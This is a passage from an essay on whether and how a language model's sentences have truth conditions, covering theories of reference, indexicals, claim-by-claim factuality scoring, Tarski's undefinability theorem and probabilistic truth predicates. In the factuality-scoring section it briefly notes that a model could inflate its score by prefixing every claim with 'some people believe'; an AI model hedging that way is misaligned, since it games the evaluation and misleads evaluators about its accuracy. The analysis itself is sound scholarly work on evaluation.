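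A researcher can also edit the description, for example by changing "Greg lives in Italy" to "Greg lives in France", then rebuild the vector and put it back into the first model. If the model then answers "French" when asked what language Greg's neighbours speak, it is using the state roughly as the description implies. But it would give the same answer if the state meant "the text says that Greg lives in France". To distinguish these two translations, the researcher could add a sentence to the original text revealing that the claim about Greg is a lie. The state should then disappear if it means "Greg lives in Italy", but remain if it means "the text says that Greg lives in Italy".

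## Truth conditions for the sentences a language model writes

An activation vector needs interpretation before anyone can call it true or false, but a model's output seems not to, because it is already in English or another public language. The simplest proposal is that a sentence has the same truth condition whether a model or a person writes it. If a model writes "Lyon is in France", the sentence is true if and only if Lyon is in France. On this proposal, the truth-bearers are sentences, English supplies the base and composition clauses, and a reader can check the sentence against a map without examining the network.

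The proposal assumes that "Lyon" refers to a city when a model produces the word, as it does when a geographer writes it. Philosophers dispute this. The proposal also assumes that English has a truth definition that can be applied to the model's sentences, which Tarski doubted.

### Five positions and one sentence

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the dispute over reference into five positions. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text ("Lyon is in France" implies "Lyon is in Europe"), from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world ("Lyon" refers to a particular city).

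The positions give different results for a confused model. Suppose a model has swapped Lyon and Geneva, two cities on the Rhône, so that its internal states for "Lyon" relate to its other states as Geneva relates to other places, and vice versa. The model writes "Lyon is in Switzerland."

| Position | What follows for "Lyon is in Switzerland" |
|---|---|
| Models have syntax and no semantics | It is neither true nor false |
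| Models have only inferential semantics | It implies "Lyon is not in France" but is not about any city |
| Words refer through the structure of the model's internal states | It is about Geneva, and true |
| Words refer through their history in a community of speakers | It is about Lyon, and false |
| Only chatbots, which learn from human feedback, have reference | It is about Lyon and false if a chatbot writes it, but not if a model trained only to predict text does |

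Only the fourth position always agrees with the simple proposal. Søgaard thinks the first two are nearly the same view. Most models are too small to store all their training text, so they have to infer missing words, which requires knowledge such as the fact that cars are vehicles. Someone who denied models even inferential semantics would have to explain all the models' inferences as memorisation.

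Søgaard supports the third position by pointing out that researchers can align the word vectors of two languages by their geometry alone, without example translations, and read off which words correspond. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. But the method matches one set of vectors with another, so it would still pair the French word "Lyon" with the English word "Lyon" if both models had swapped Lyon with Geneva in the same way. He calls this weak referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world and not to the world itself, whereas a T-sentence about Lyon has to refer to the actual city.

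Søgaard himself defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and history can establish reference. He suggests that structure is the more natural basis for colour words and history for proper names. His view therefore seems to agree with the fourth position about "Lyon".

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the main argument for the fourth position. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

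Luke's only source is a one-sentence article containing the same mistake, so the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This illustrates externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

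The argument answers the objection that language models lack grounding. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained on text receives only form and has never seen Lyon, so the objection is that its word "Lyon" cannot be about the city. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories. A chain of speakers connects the city to that text, as in causal theories of how names like "Cicero" refer. This history can determine what the model's word refers to even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing who Peano was.

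The reply works only if a model counts as a member of the community, or at least if its output continues the community's use of words. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled this, but they point out that models use language much as members do. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences from a word, such as "this is a tree" from "this is an elm", but connections between words are what a model trained on text is best placed to learn.

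*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* warns that this can make reference look too simple, as if it were only a link from the output through the training data to an object. Søgaard similarly argues that a model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model, but nobody would say that it understood English.

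This is a serious objection to a theory of understanding, but a sentence can be true or false even if whatever produced it doesn't understand it. If someone photocopies a page that places Lyon in Switzerland, the copy contains a false sentence, although the photocopier understands nothing. However, the words must appear because of how people used them. If a network with random weights produced "Lyon is in Switzerland" by accident, its output would be like the ants' tracks. This requirement fits a suggestion by Lederman and Mahowald, quoted by Søgaard, that models produce new text with derivative meaning by copying words from their training data and combining them in ways that depend on how intelligible that data is. A name that a model makes up has no history of use, so in a sentence about "the city of Staakess", the name would have to get its reference some other way.

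The same distinction helps assess the fifth position, on which a model's words refer only after training on human feedback. Søgaard imagines a model already so good at dialogue that this training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original, yet only the chatbot's words would refer, which he finds absurd. But externalists hold that identical patterns can differ in reference when their histories differ, as Luke's and the ants' do. If the example refuted the fifth position, it would therefore also threaten the fourth. A better reason to reject the fifth is that it does not explain why feedback is needed when the training text already connects "Lyon" with the city.

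### Which Paris?

"Paris" names both the capital of France and a town in Texas. The sentence "Paris has fewer than 30,000 inhabitants" is true if "Paris" names the town and false if it names the capital. Training text could connect a model to the histories of both uses of the name.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only a speaker's intentions can settle what an ambiguous word means. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention, not her hearers' interpretation, seems to determine what "bat" meant. They argue that models lack such intentions, so nothing determines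 what a model's "bat" means.

A model's words can take their meaning from other speakers only in special cases. If Sita reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word "bat" takes its meaning from that person's use of it. A model that composes a new sentence about Paris has no particular speaker to take its meaning from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that seem to have one meaning. They argue that marks mean something only under a convention, and that the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about the trunk of a car in British English. They conclude that all of a model's outputs are meaningless.

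The cases support a weaker conclusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conventions limit what a speaker can mean. Sita can't use "boot" to mean a car's trunk when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. If a user asks about small towns in Texas, similar limits mean that "Paris" in the answer can only refer to the Texas town. Where several readings remain, we could call a sentence true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and neither otherwise. Many outputs would then have a truth value, though some would not.

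They would answer that conventions apply only to someone with the right intentions. How hard this condition is to meet depends on which intention is required. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke's "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that the speaker intend to use the name as other people do. Whether a model can meet it depends on the content of its internal states.

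Hattiangadi and Schoubye also agree that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. A reader who takes "Lyon is in Switzerland" as ordinary English will form a false belief whether or not the model meant anything. Someone who accepts their argument can therefore still define truth for the sentence as readers understand it, and the results will be the same for most purposes.

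### Truth as agreement

In *Do Large Language Models Defend Inferentialist Semantics?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism instead of starting from reference. On this view, the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning. Much of this reasoning consists of material inferences, which people accept because of what the words mean and not because of logical form. Examples are "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" and "Lyon is in Switzerland, so it is not in France." A model learns such patterns from text without being given any rules of logic, and Arai and Tsugawa take this as evidence that inferentialism suits it.

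Arai and Tsugawa reject truth conditions that concern the world outside the model. If every "Apples are red" in the training text became "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored. People can also change its answers by rating them differently. Nothing guarantees that the model represents the world, so Arai and Tsugawa think that truth-conditional semantics would make its sentences meaningless. This does not follow, because a sentence that results from false text can still have a truth condition. Luke wrote his sentence about Peano because of a false article, and the sentence has a truth condition and is false. The model trained on altered text would likewise write false sentences about apples.

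One proposal uses a consensus theory of truth instead of correspondence with the world. It defines truth in a language model as agreement among the people who give the model feedback. "Lyon is in Switzerland" would be true in the model if and only if those people agree that Lyon is in Switzerland. This biconditional is not a T-sentence, because its right-hand side is about what people agree on, not where Lyon is. The definition would fail Convention T even if those people never made a mistake.

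Agreement does not follow Tarski's composition clauses either. Suppose Anna accepts two statements, Ben accepts only the first and Carla accepts only the second. If a majority counts as agreement, the three agree on each statement but not on the conjunction, which only Anna accepts. If agreement must be unanimous, they agree that at least one of the statements is true, but they don't agree on either statement. A recursive definition could apply the consensus test only to simple sentences and use Tarski's clauses for compound ones, but "true" would then no longer mean "agreed" for compound sentences.

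Arai and Tsugawa also describe Brandom's account of the word "true", which fits Convention T much better. On this account, "true" works like a pronoun that refers back to a sentence, so calling "Lyon is in France" true is in effect repeating that Lyon is in France. The two accounts give different results whenever the raters agree on something false. Arai and Tsugawa say that their case against truth conditions depends on which theory of truth those conditions use, and they leave room for a truth-conditional semantics based on another theory.

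### English as the object language

If a model's words do refer, its sentences can get their truth conditions from English only if English sentences have truth conditions. Davidson quotes two doubts from Tarski's 1933 paper. One is that everyday language gives rise to the liar paradox, and the other is that it is too irregular for exact methods. Applying such methods would first require specifying the language's structure and removing its ambiguities, and Tarski doubted that the result would still be a natural language.

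Tarski was a little more hopeful in 1944. He said that the problem of defining truth for everyday language has no exact solution, because we don't know precisely which of its expressions are sentences. But he thought we could solve it approximately by replacing the language, or the part of interest, with one that has an exact structure and differs from the original as little as possible.

Davidson wanted to explain the language people speak, so he could not use a reformed English. He planned to start with the formal language most like English, which already has a truth definition. Because people explain this formal language in English, it is a part of English for anyone who has learned it. He would then match ordinary sentences with sentences in this part. For example, a mechanical rule could turn "The Romans founded Lyon" into "Lyon was founded by the Romans". Since the two have the same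 truth condition, the rule would extend the definition to every passive sentence of this form. Gottlob Frege had already shown how to treat many uses of "all", "some" and "none".

Davidson thought ambiguity less harmful than Tarski did. If the metalanguage is also English, "'Paris is small' is true if and only if Paris is small" has the same ambiguity on both sides, so the theory is still true, although it doesn't specify which Paris a given speaker means. Words of praise cause no special trouble either. "'Lyon is beautiful' is true if and only if Lyon is beautiful" is a good T-sentence, because whatever is mysterious about beauty is equally mysterious on both sides.

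Truth conditions are harder to give for sentences whose grammar hides their logical structure. "Lyon is a large French city" cannot be analyzed as "Lyon is large and Lyon is a French city". Since every French city is a European city, that analysis would imply "Lyon is a large European city", but a city can be large for France without being large for Europe. Treating "large French city" as a single predicate avoids the false inference but hides what the phrase has in common with "large French river". It would also require a new clause for each of an unlimited number of such phrases. Davidson made this point with "good actress".

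He listed other constructions that nobody could yet handle, including adverbs, "if" sentences about what would have happened, and sentences about probability, causes and belief. Questions and commands seem to have no truth value. Linguists have since developed formal treatments of many of these, partly in a tradition that goes back to Richard Montague. A single sentence from a chatbot can easily contain several of these constructions, as in "Historians believe that Lyon probably grew quickly because of its rivers." The second assumption is therefore safe for "Lyon is in France" but much less safe for a typical paragraph of output.

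### "I was updated yesterday"

Some sentences change their truth value with the speaker and the day. Davidson dealt with them by making truth a relation between a sentence, a person and a time. "I am tired" is true as spoken by p at t if and only if p is tired at t. For a sentence that chatbots might write, the corresponding clause is:

"I was updated yesterday" is true as written by p at t if and only if someone updated p on the day before the day that contains t.

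This has the form Convention T requires, adapted for context. For a human speaker, p and t are usually obvious. Suppose that on a Tuesday a company replaces the weights behind its chatbot with a set that finished training in August. On Wednesday the chatbot writes to a user in a new conversation, "I was updated yesterday."

| What p is | Did someone update p on Tuesday? | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|
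| the chatbot, as a service that people use | yes, it received new weights | true |
| the set of weights that produced the sentence | no, it has not changed since August | false |
| the process running this conversation | no, it did not exist on Tuesday | false |

The clause doesn't specify which of these to use. Most users would probably take "I" to mean the service, because that is what they have a name for and what the company advertises as updated. But "I have 70 billion weights" is most naturally about the weights, and "I made a mistake earlier" about the conversation. A definition that always used the same p would therefore give some of these sentences the wrong meaning.

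The definition also has to specify which time t is. The company might store an answer the model wrote on Wednesday and show it to a second user on Thursday. "Yesterday" then means Tuesday if t is when the model wrote the sentence, and Wednesday if t is when the second user reads it. On the service reading, the sentence is true in the first case and false in the second. A clause for "yesterday" may also need a place, since a server in California and a user in Tokyo are often on different dates.

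Words like "I" and "yesterday" show a limit of inherited reference. A model can inherit the reference of "Lyon" because people in the training text used the name for the same city. Each of those people used "I" for themselves, so the model can inherit only the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and someone still has to work out who that is.

Arai and Tsugawa suggest treating demonstratives such as "that book" as references back to earlier words. This works when a model writes "Lyon is on the Rhône. That city has two rivers," but not when it starts a conversation with "I was updated yesterday," because there are no earlier words for "I" or "yesterday" to refer back to.

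### Checking an answer claim by claim

Evaluators can check whether a long answer is true by splitting it into atomic claims, which are short statements that make sense on their own, and judging each against a source such as an encyclopedia. Another language model often does the splitting, the judging or both. The usual score is the percentage of claims that the source supports.

Suppose a model writes: "Lyon is south-west of Geneva. It is a large city with about half a million people, and the Romans probably founded it in 43 BC." A splitter might produce four claims:

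1. Lyon is south-west of Geneva.
2. Lyon is a large city.
3. Lyon has about half a million people.
4. The Romans founded Lyon in 43 BC.

The method resembles a truth definition in which the judge's verdicts replace the base clauses and "and" is the only way to combine claims. But a base clause for "x is south-west of y" would be about the two places, whereas the judge compares a sentence with a passage. If the encyclopedia is wrong about Lyon's population, the judge can accept a false claim, and if it doesn't mention the population, the judge may mark a true claim as unsupported.

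Atomic claims are whole sentences, so splitting a sentence into them can lose the information that a single object meets several conditions, which Tarski used satisfaction to keep. "Some French city is on the Rhône and has more than a million people" becomes "Some French city is on the Rhône" and "Some French city has more than a million people". Both are true, the first because of Lyon and the second because of Paris, but the original is false. Splitting claims joined by "or", "if" or "because" can also change what was claimed. For example, "If Lyon is in Switzerland, it is not in France" does not imply that Lyon is in Switzerland.

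Even when "and" is the right way to combine the claims, a high average score doesn't mean that the whole answer is likely to be true. If an answer makes ten claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the average score is 95 per cent, but the chance that all ten are true depends on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Claims in the same answer are often not independent. If the model has confused Lyon with Geneva, for example, many of them will be false together. The chance that all ten are true is highest, at 95 per cent, when the claims are either all true or all false. It is lowest when no two are ever false together, at 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50 per cent.

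The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the answer. If one of four claims is false, the score is 75 per cent. If the splitter divides one of the true claims into three true ones, five of six claims are true and the score rises to 83 per cent, although the answer has not changed and the conjunction of its claims is still false.

The judge's errors matter most when the answers are good. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 claims are true and that the judge correctly labels 90 per cent of the true claims and 90 per cent of the false ones. It rejects 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. It accepts 860 claims, so the model appears 86 per cent accurate when it is actually 95 per cent accurate. If the judge's errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims has a 35 per cent chance of passing without a rejection.

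Three of the four claims about Lyon also depend on how the splitter and the judge treat particular words. "Lyon is a large city" has no clear truth value until someone chooses what to compare Lyon with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other boys his age and false compared with people in general. A splitter can remove the information that shows which comparison is meant, so if the answer was about French cities, the claim should read "Lyon is large for a French city." Even then, there is no exact population at which a city becomes large, so two careful judges can disagree about a borderline case without either being wrong about the facts.

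In the fourth claim, the splitter has dropped "probably". If the Romans had founded the city a year later, the judge would mark the claim false, although the model's sentence gave the date only as probable. Keeping the word creates another problem, because "The Romans probably founded Lyon in 43 BC" could be reasonable on the evidence even if the date is wrong. A model could also protect its score by putting "some people believe" before every claim, since almost any claim would then be true. One way to test "probably" is to collect many claims that contain it and count how many are true without it. This measures how well the model uses the word overall, but doesn't give any single claim a truth value.

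The third claim is right only if the splitter has read "it" correctly. If the splitter had replaced "it" with "Geneva", the judge would have rejected a claim the model never made, because Geneva has far fewer than half a million people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a harder case: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them, which gives four readings. The most natural reading is perhaps that Maya is wearing her own, but if the reader knows Sita can't see far without her red glasses, it becomes more likely that Sita is wearing her own. A splitter that works on one sentence at a time would miss this.

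By replacing pronouns and filling in comparisons, a splitter informally turns ordinary sentences into ones that a theory can handle, which Davidson hoped to do by rule. For "I was updated yesterday", it would have to supply a speaker and a date. Depending on whether it chose the service or the weights as the speaker, the company's records could then confirm that the service received new weights on Tuesday or that the weights themselves had not changed since August.

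## Limits set by the undefinability of truth

A chatbot can write "Everything in this answer is true", which is a claim about the truth of its own sentences. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. His theorem limits what any classifier can do with arithmetic, and it constrains any system whose use of "true" covers every sentence it can write. It doesn't show that a language model can't represent truth at all.

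### The theorem and its proof

The language of arithmetic is about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and has symbols for addition, multiplication, "not", "and" and the quantifiers. Logicians give each of its formulas a number, so that statements about numbers can also be read as statements about formulas. Tarski's theorem is that the language has no formula True(x) that holds of a sentence's number exactly when the sentence is true.

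Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held exactly when x was the number of a true sentence of arithmetic. We could then write a formula D(x): "x is the number of a formula with one free variable, and putting x into that formula gives a sentence that is not true." Arithmetic can express the substitution as a calculation on the formula's number. Let d be the number of D. Then D(d) is true if and only if putting d into formula number d gives a sentence that is not true. But formula number d is D, so that sentence is D(d) itself, and D(d) is true exactly when it is not true. This is a contradiction. Since arithmetic can express everything else in D, it cannot express True(x).

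The proof needs classical negation and a language that can describe its own formulas well enough to construct D. Tarski thought that names for the sentences would be enough, along with the word "true" and classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives a counterexample, based on work by Anil Gupta. Its language has quotation marks for naming sentences, "true" as its only predicate, and three extra names:

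- A is the sentence "B is true or C is true".
- B is the sentence "A is true".
- C is the sentence "A is not true".

All the T-sentences for A, B and C hold if A and B are true and C is not, and the T-sentences for the rest of the language can be made to hold too. The language contains its own truth predicate without contradiction because no sentence in it is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not true.

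### What follows for a trained classifier

No classifier that runs at finite precision can accept exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Such a classifier computes a computable function, meaning one that some program can calculate, and for every such function, arithmetic has a formula that defines it. If the classifier accepted exactly the true sentences, its formula would define arithmetical truth, which is impossible. An exact real-number weight could encode every truth of arithmetic in its digits, but no computer can store such a weight.

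We can construct a sentence that a given classifier gets wrong. The method that produced D(d) also produces a sentence G equivalent to "the classifier does not accept G". If the classifier accepts G, then G is false, and if it doesn't, G is true. There is no paradox, because anyone can run the classifier on G and learn whether G is true. Developers could then add G to the training data, but the retrained classifier would be a different function, and the same method would produce a new sentence that it gets wrong.

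This has little practical effect on a language model. G has to describe the classifier, including its weights, so for a model with billions of weights G would normally be longer than any text the model accepts. The theorem concerns arithmetical sentences of every length, but a model with a maximum input length can accept only finitely many. Some table of truth values is right about all of those, although nobody knows how to compile it. The theorem also doesn't explain why the probes that Poulis and colleagues tested failed on equations with three operations, since a calculator can check such equations.

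### Languages that escape the theorem

Many restricted languages, including the three-city language, have a classifier that is always right. Raatikainen points out that even the weakest theories to which logicians usually apply Tarski's theorem have only infinite models, and asks what changes if the universe is finite.

A perfect classifier can also exist for an infinite domain. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every sentence about the real numbers in the language of addition, multiplication and order. It replaces each formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. For example, "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" becomes "b² − 4c is at least 0". "For every b, some x satisfies x² + bx − 1 = 0" therefore reduces to "for every b, b² + 4 is at least 0", which is true. Tarski's undefinability theorem doesn't apply because no formula in this language picks out the whole numbers from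 the other real numbers, so whole numbers can't be used within the language to describe its own formulas. Training might still fail to find the perfect classifier, and the algorithm can take impractically long on complicated sentences.

Arithmetic can also define truth for its sentences of the form "some number passes a certain check", where the check is a finite calculation. One example is "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". Such a sentence is true if and only if some number passes the check it describes. That condition has the same form, so arithmetic can express it. A liar sentence would need the negation of the condition, "no number passes the check", which has a different form, so the definition does not cover it.

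Further formulas cover sentences with two alternating quantifiers, three, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Azriel Levy proved a similar result for set theory, where every sentence is provably equivalent to one covered by some formula in the series, though no single formula covers them all. As with other truth definitions, knowing the condition under which a sentence is true may not tell us whether it is true. For example, a search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will eventually find one if it exists, but will never end if none does.

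Finally, the theorem allows a richer language to define truth for a weaker one. Set theory, for example, can define truth for all of arithmetic. Defining truth for set theory requires a still richer language, and logicians usually give that definition informally in English. The essay *Infinitesimally False* raises the worry that people could therefore interpret only AI systems that are, in a semantic sense, less capable than people. But "less capable" here means having less expressive power, not less intelligence. A mathematician can state the truth conditions of every arithmetical sentence a program writes, even if the program proves theorems that no mathematician could. The worry is more serious for a system that writes in the researcher's own language, including the word "true", because the researcher then has no richer language available.

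*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to generative models under the right conditions. It considers systems that reason in the language of arithmetic and rules out a complete truth predicate for all their arithmetical sentences. The claim that a language model cannot represent truth leaves out these conditions. A direction in activation space could classify every statement about cities correctly without contradicting Tarski's theorem. The same theorem applies to people, who can still recognise that "Lyon is in France" is true.

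### One liar sentence, three treatments

The theorem does restrict a system that applies "true" to all its own sentences. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer:

1. Lyon is in France.
2. Sentence 1 is true.
3. Sentence 3 is not true.

Sentence 3 is a liar sentence.

In Tarski's hierarchy, each use of "true" belongs to a level. "True₁" applies only to sentences that do not contain "true", "true₂" applies to those and to sentences containing "true₁", and so on. If sentence 3 means "Sentence 3 is not true₁", it contains "true₁", so "true₁" does not apply to it. Sentence 3 is therefore correct, and we can call it true₂ without contradiction.

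The levels are hard to assign in conversation. If a chatbot writes "Everything the user writes is true", its "true" must have a higher level than any in the user's sentences. If the user writes the same about the chatbot, each "true" must have a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Saul Kripke made this objection in 1975 (*Liar Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). The phrase "true at some level" would also bring back the liar paradox, so defenders of the hierarchy have to explain why nobody can use it.

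Kripke proposed a single truth predicate that leaves some sentences undecided. At the start, "true" is undecided for every sentence. At each step, we use the sentences already decided to evaluate the others. "Not S" is undecided if S is, and a conjunction is false if either half is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undecided. Once decided, a sentence keeps its value, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another step would change nothing. At the fixed point, S and "S is true" are both true, both false, or both undecided.

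Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently developed the revision theory, which starts with a guess about which sentences are true and revises it using the T-sentences. The table starts with the guess that none of the chatbot's three sentences is true.

| Step | Kripke: sentences 1, 2, 3 | Revision: sentences 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undecided, undecided, undecided | not true, not true, not true |
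| 1 | true, undecided, undecided | true, not true, true |
| 2 | true, true, undecided | true, true, not true |
| 3 | true, true, undecided | true, true, true |

Sentence 3 never gets a value in Kripke's construction, and it changes value at every step of the revision. The two methods also differ on sentences that aren't paradoxical. In Gupta's example, A, B and C remain undecided in Kripke's construction because each depends on the others. Under revision, any initial guess settles within three steps, with A and B true and C not true. Most people would reach the same result by reasoning that A is either true or not, so B or C is true, and therefore A is true.

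Some facts about Kripke's construction are hard to state in its own language. Sentence 3 never enters the list of true sentences, so we would like to say that it is not true. But "Sentence 3 is not true" is sentence 3 itself, which is undecided. Adding the phrase "determinately true" would let us say that sentence 3 is not determinately true, but it would also let us write "This sentence is not determinately true," which raises the same problem. Likewise, when we call sentence 3 unstable in revision theory, we are describing the whole process from outside.

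### Probability in place of truth

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász assigned probabilities to sentences instead of leaving some undecided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, announced the draft in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and described it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. In an excerpt there, the objection to languages with undecided sentences is that they have no predicate to identify those sentences and no limit on their number.

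Let Pr be a function that gives each sentence a probability. It is coherent if it assigns 1 to logical truths, assigns the same value to equivalent sentences, and satisfies Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ). *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a coherent function is equivalent to a distribution of weight over interpretations of the language. Pr(φ) is the total weight of the interpretations in which φ is true, and Tarski's clauses define truth within each interpretation.

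The next step is to add a symbol P to the language, intended to stand for Pr. We might require that, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

This requirement cannot be met. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". G is a liar sentence if being true means having probability 1. With a = −1 and b = 1, the requirement implies that Pr(G) < 1 if and only if "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. But "P(G) < 1" is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) is less than 1 if and only if it equals 1.

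Christiano and his colleagues therefore kept only one direction, which they called the reflection principle:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Yudkowsky illustrates the reflection principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which can be written as a sentence H equivalent to "P(H) < 0.3". If Pr(H) were below 0.3, the principle would give "P(H) < 0.3" probability 1, so Pr(H) would be 1. If Pr(H) were above 0.3, the principle would give "P(H) > 0.3" probability 1, so Pr(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so Pr(H) is exactly 0.3.

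The strict inequalities prevent a contradiction at 0.3. If the principle used ≤, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and "P(H) = 0.3" would have probability 1. Pr(H) would then be 0, not 0.3. With strict inequalities, "P(H) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001" has probability 1, as does every narrower range around 0.3. But "P(H) < 0.3" has probability 0.3, because it is equivalent to H.

By the same reasoning, the liar sentence G, defined as "P(G) < 1", has a probability of exactly 1, although it is false of the actual function Pr. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, because "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on also have probability 1.

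### Why such a function exists

The proof that some function obeys the reflection principle starts with any coherent function Q and all the statements "a < P(φ) < b" for which Q(φ) is between a and b. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent functions that give all these statements probability 1. Q obeys the principle if it belongs to f(Q).

We can see how this works for H alone.

| Q(H) | Possible values of Pr(H) for functions in f(Q) |
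|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 |
| exactly 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | 0 |

Only 0.3 is among its own possible values. To handle all sentences at once, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the space of functions to be convex (an average of two coherent functions is coherent) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Each set f(Q) must also be convex and nonempty. If a sequence of functions Q converges, and a sequence formed by choosing one member from each f(Q) also converges, then the limit of the second sequence must belong to the set f(Q) for the limit of the first.

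This last condition also depends on strict inequalities. If the limit of the functions Q gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, the functions close enough to it do too. With ≤, the limit could give φ a probability of exactly b while every function in the sequence gave it slightly more, and the argument would fail.

### What the result leaves out

The proof shows that a suitable function exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. P is also a new basic symbol, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that nobody had shown Pr to be definable in the original language. The result is therefore not an explicit definition of the kind Tarski wanted. It also concerns probability, so a true sentence that the axioms don't settle can have a probability of 0.6.

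Pr cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection principle. Suppose it did, and also gave probability 1 to the statement that P assigns equivalent sentences the same value. One instance of the principle is that if P(G) < 1, then P gives "P(G) < 1" the value 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1 whenever it was less than 1. Hence "P(G) < 1" would have probability 0, and so would G. But if Pr(G) is less than 1, the principle requires it to be 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a related result. Adding the axiom "whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1" to a weak set of axioms makes them inconsistent, although this does not exclude models in which the principle happens to be true.

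Another drawback is that the interpretations that are given weight must contain extra numbers infinitely close to 1, since no ordinary number is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. A similar problem arises for a theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed in 1987. It keeps classical logic and Tarski's composition clauses, but replaces the T-sentences with two rules. The first allows us to conclude that S is true from a proof of S, and the second allows us to conclude S from a proof that S is true. Vann McGee showed that one can prove in this theory that some property holds of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on, and also that it does not hold of every number. A theory with this feature, which logicians call ω-inconsistency, can't be about only the ordinary whole numbers, even though the feature isn't an outright contradiction.

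One could exclude this by requiring the probability of "every number is F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 to n are all F" as n grows. But a probability function that met this condition and gave 1 to every correct calculation would give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. A formula defining that function would therefore also define arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no such function is definable in arithmetic.

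### Later proposals

A function that improves over time can be computable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies logical inductors, programs that update the probability of each sentence daily, like market prices. Roughly, these prices must not let any efficient trading strategy with limited risk make unlimited profits. For each day n, take the sentence "The probability of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". A trader could profit by buying these sentences if their prices kept falling clearly below 0.5, since they would then be true, or by selling them if their prices kept rising clearly above 0.5. The prices therefore approach 0.5. Logical inductors also learn their own current probabilities, but only to within a margin that shrinks over time.

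Each of these daily sentences has an ordinary truth value because it refers to one definite output. The same is true if a user asks a language model, "How probable is it that your answer to this question will be below 30 per cent?" If the model answers 42 per cent, the statement that its answer is below 30 per cent is false, and the user can see that. The model can't give an answer that is both confident and right, but truth can still be defined for the statement from outside.

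Other researchers have added probabilities to the earlier theories of truth. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, by Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), bases a sentence's probability on how often it is true during the revision process. They also consider a probabilistic Convention T, on which φ and "φ is true" have the same probability. Under this convention, the liar sentence L has probability ½, because L is equivalent to "L is not true" and so must be as probable as its own negation. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore instead extends Kripke's construction, which allows a sentence's probability to be undecided, so that we can say only that it is somewhere from 0 to 1.

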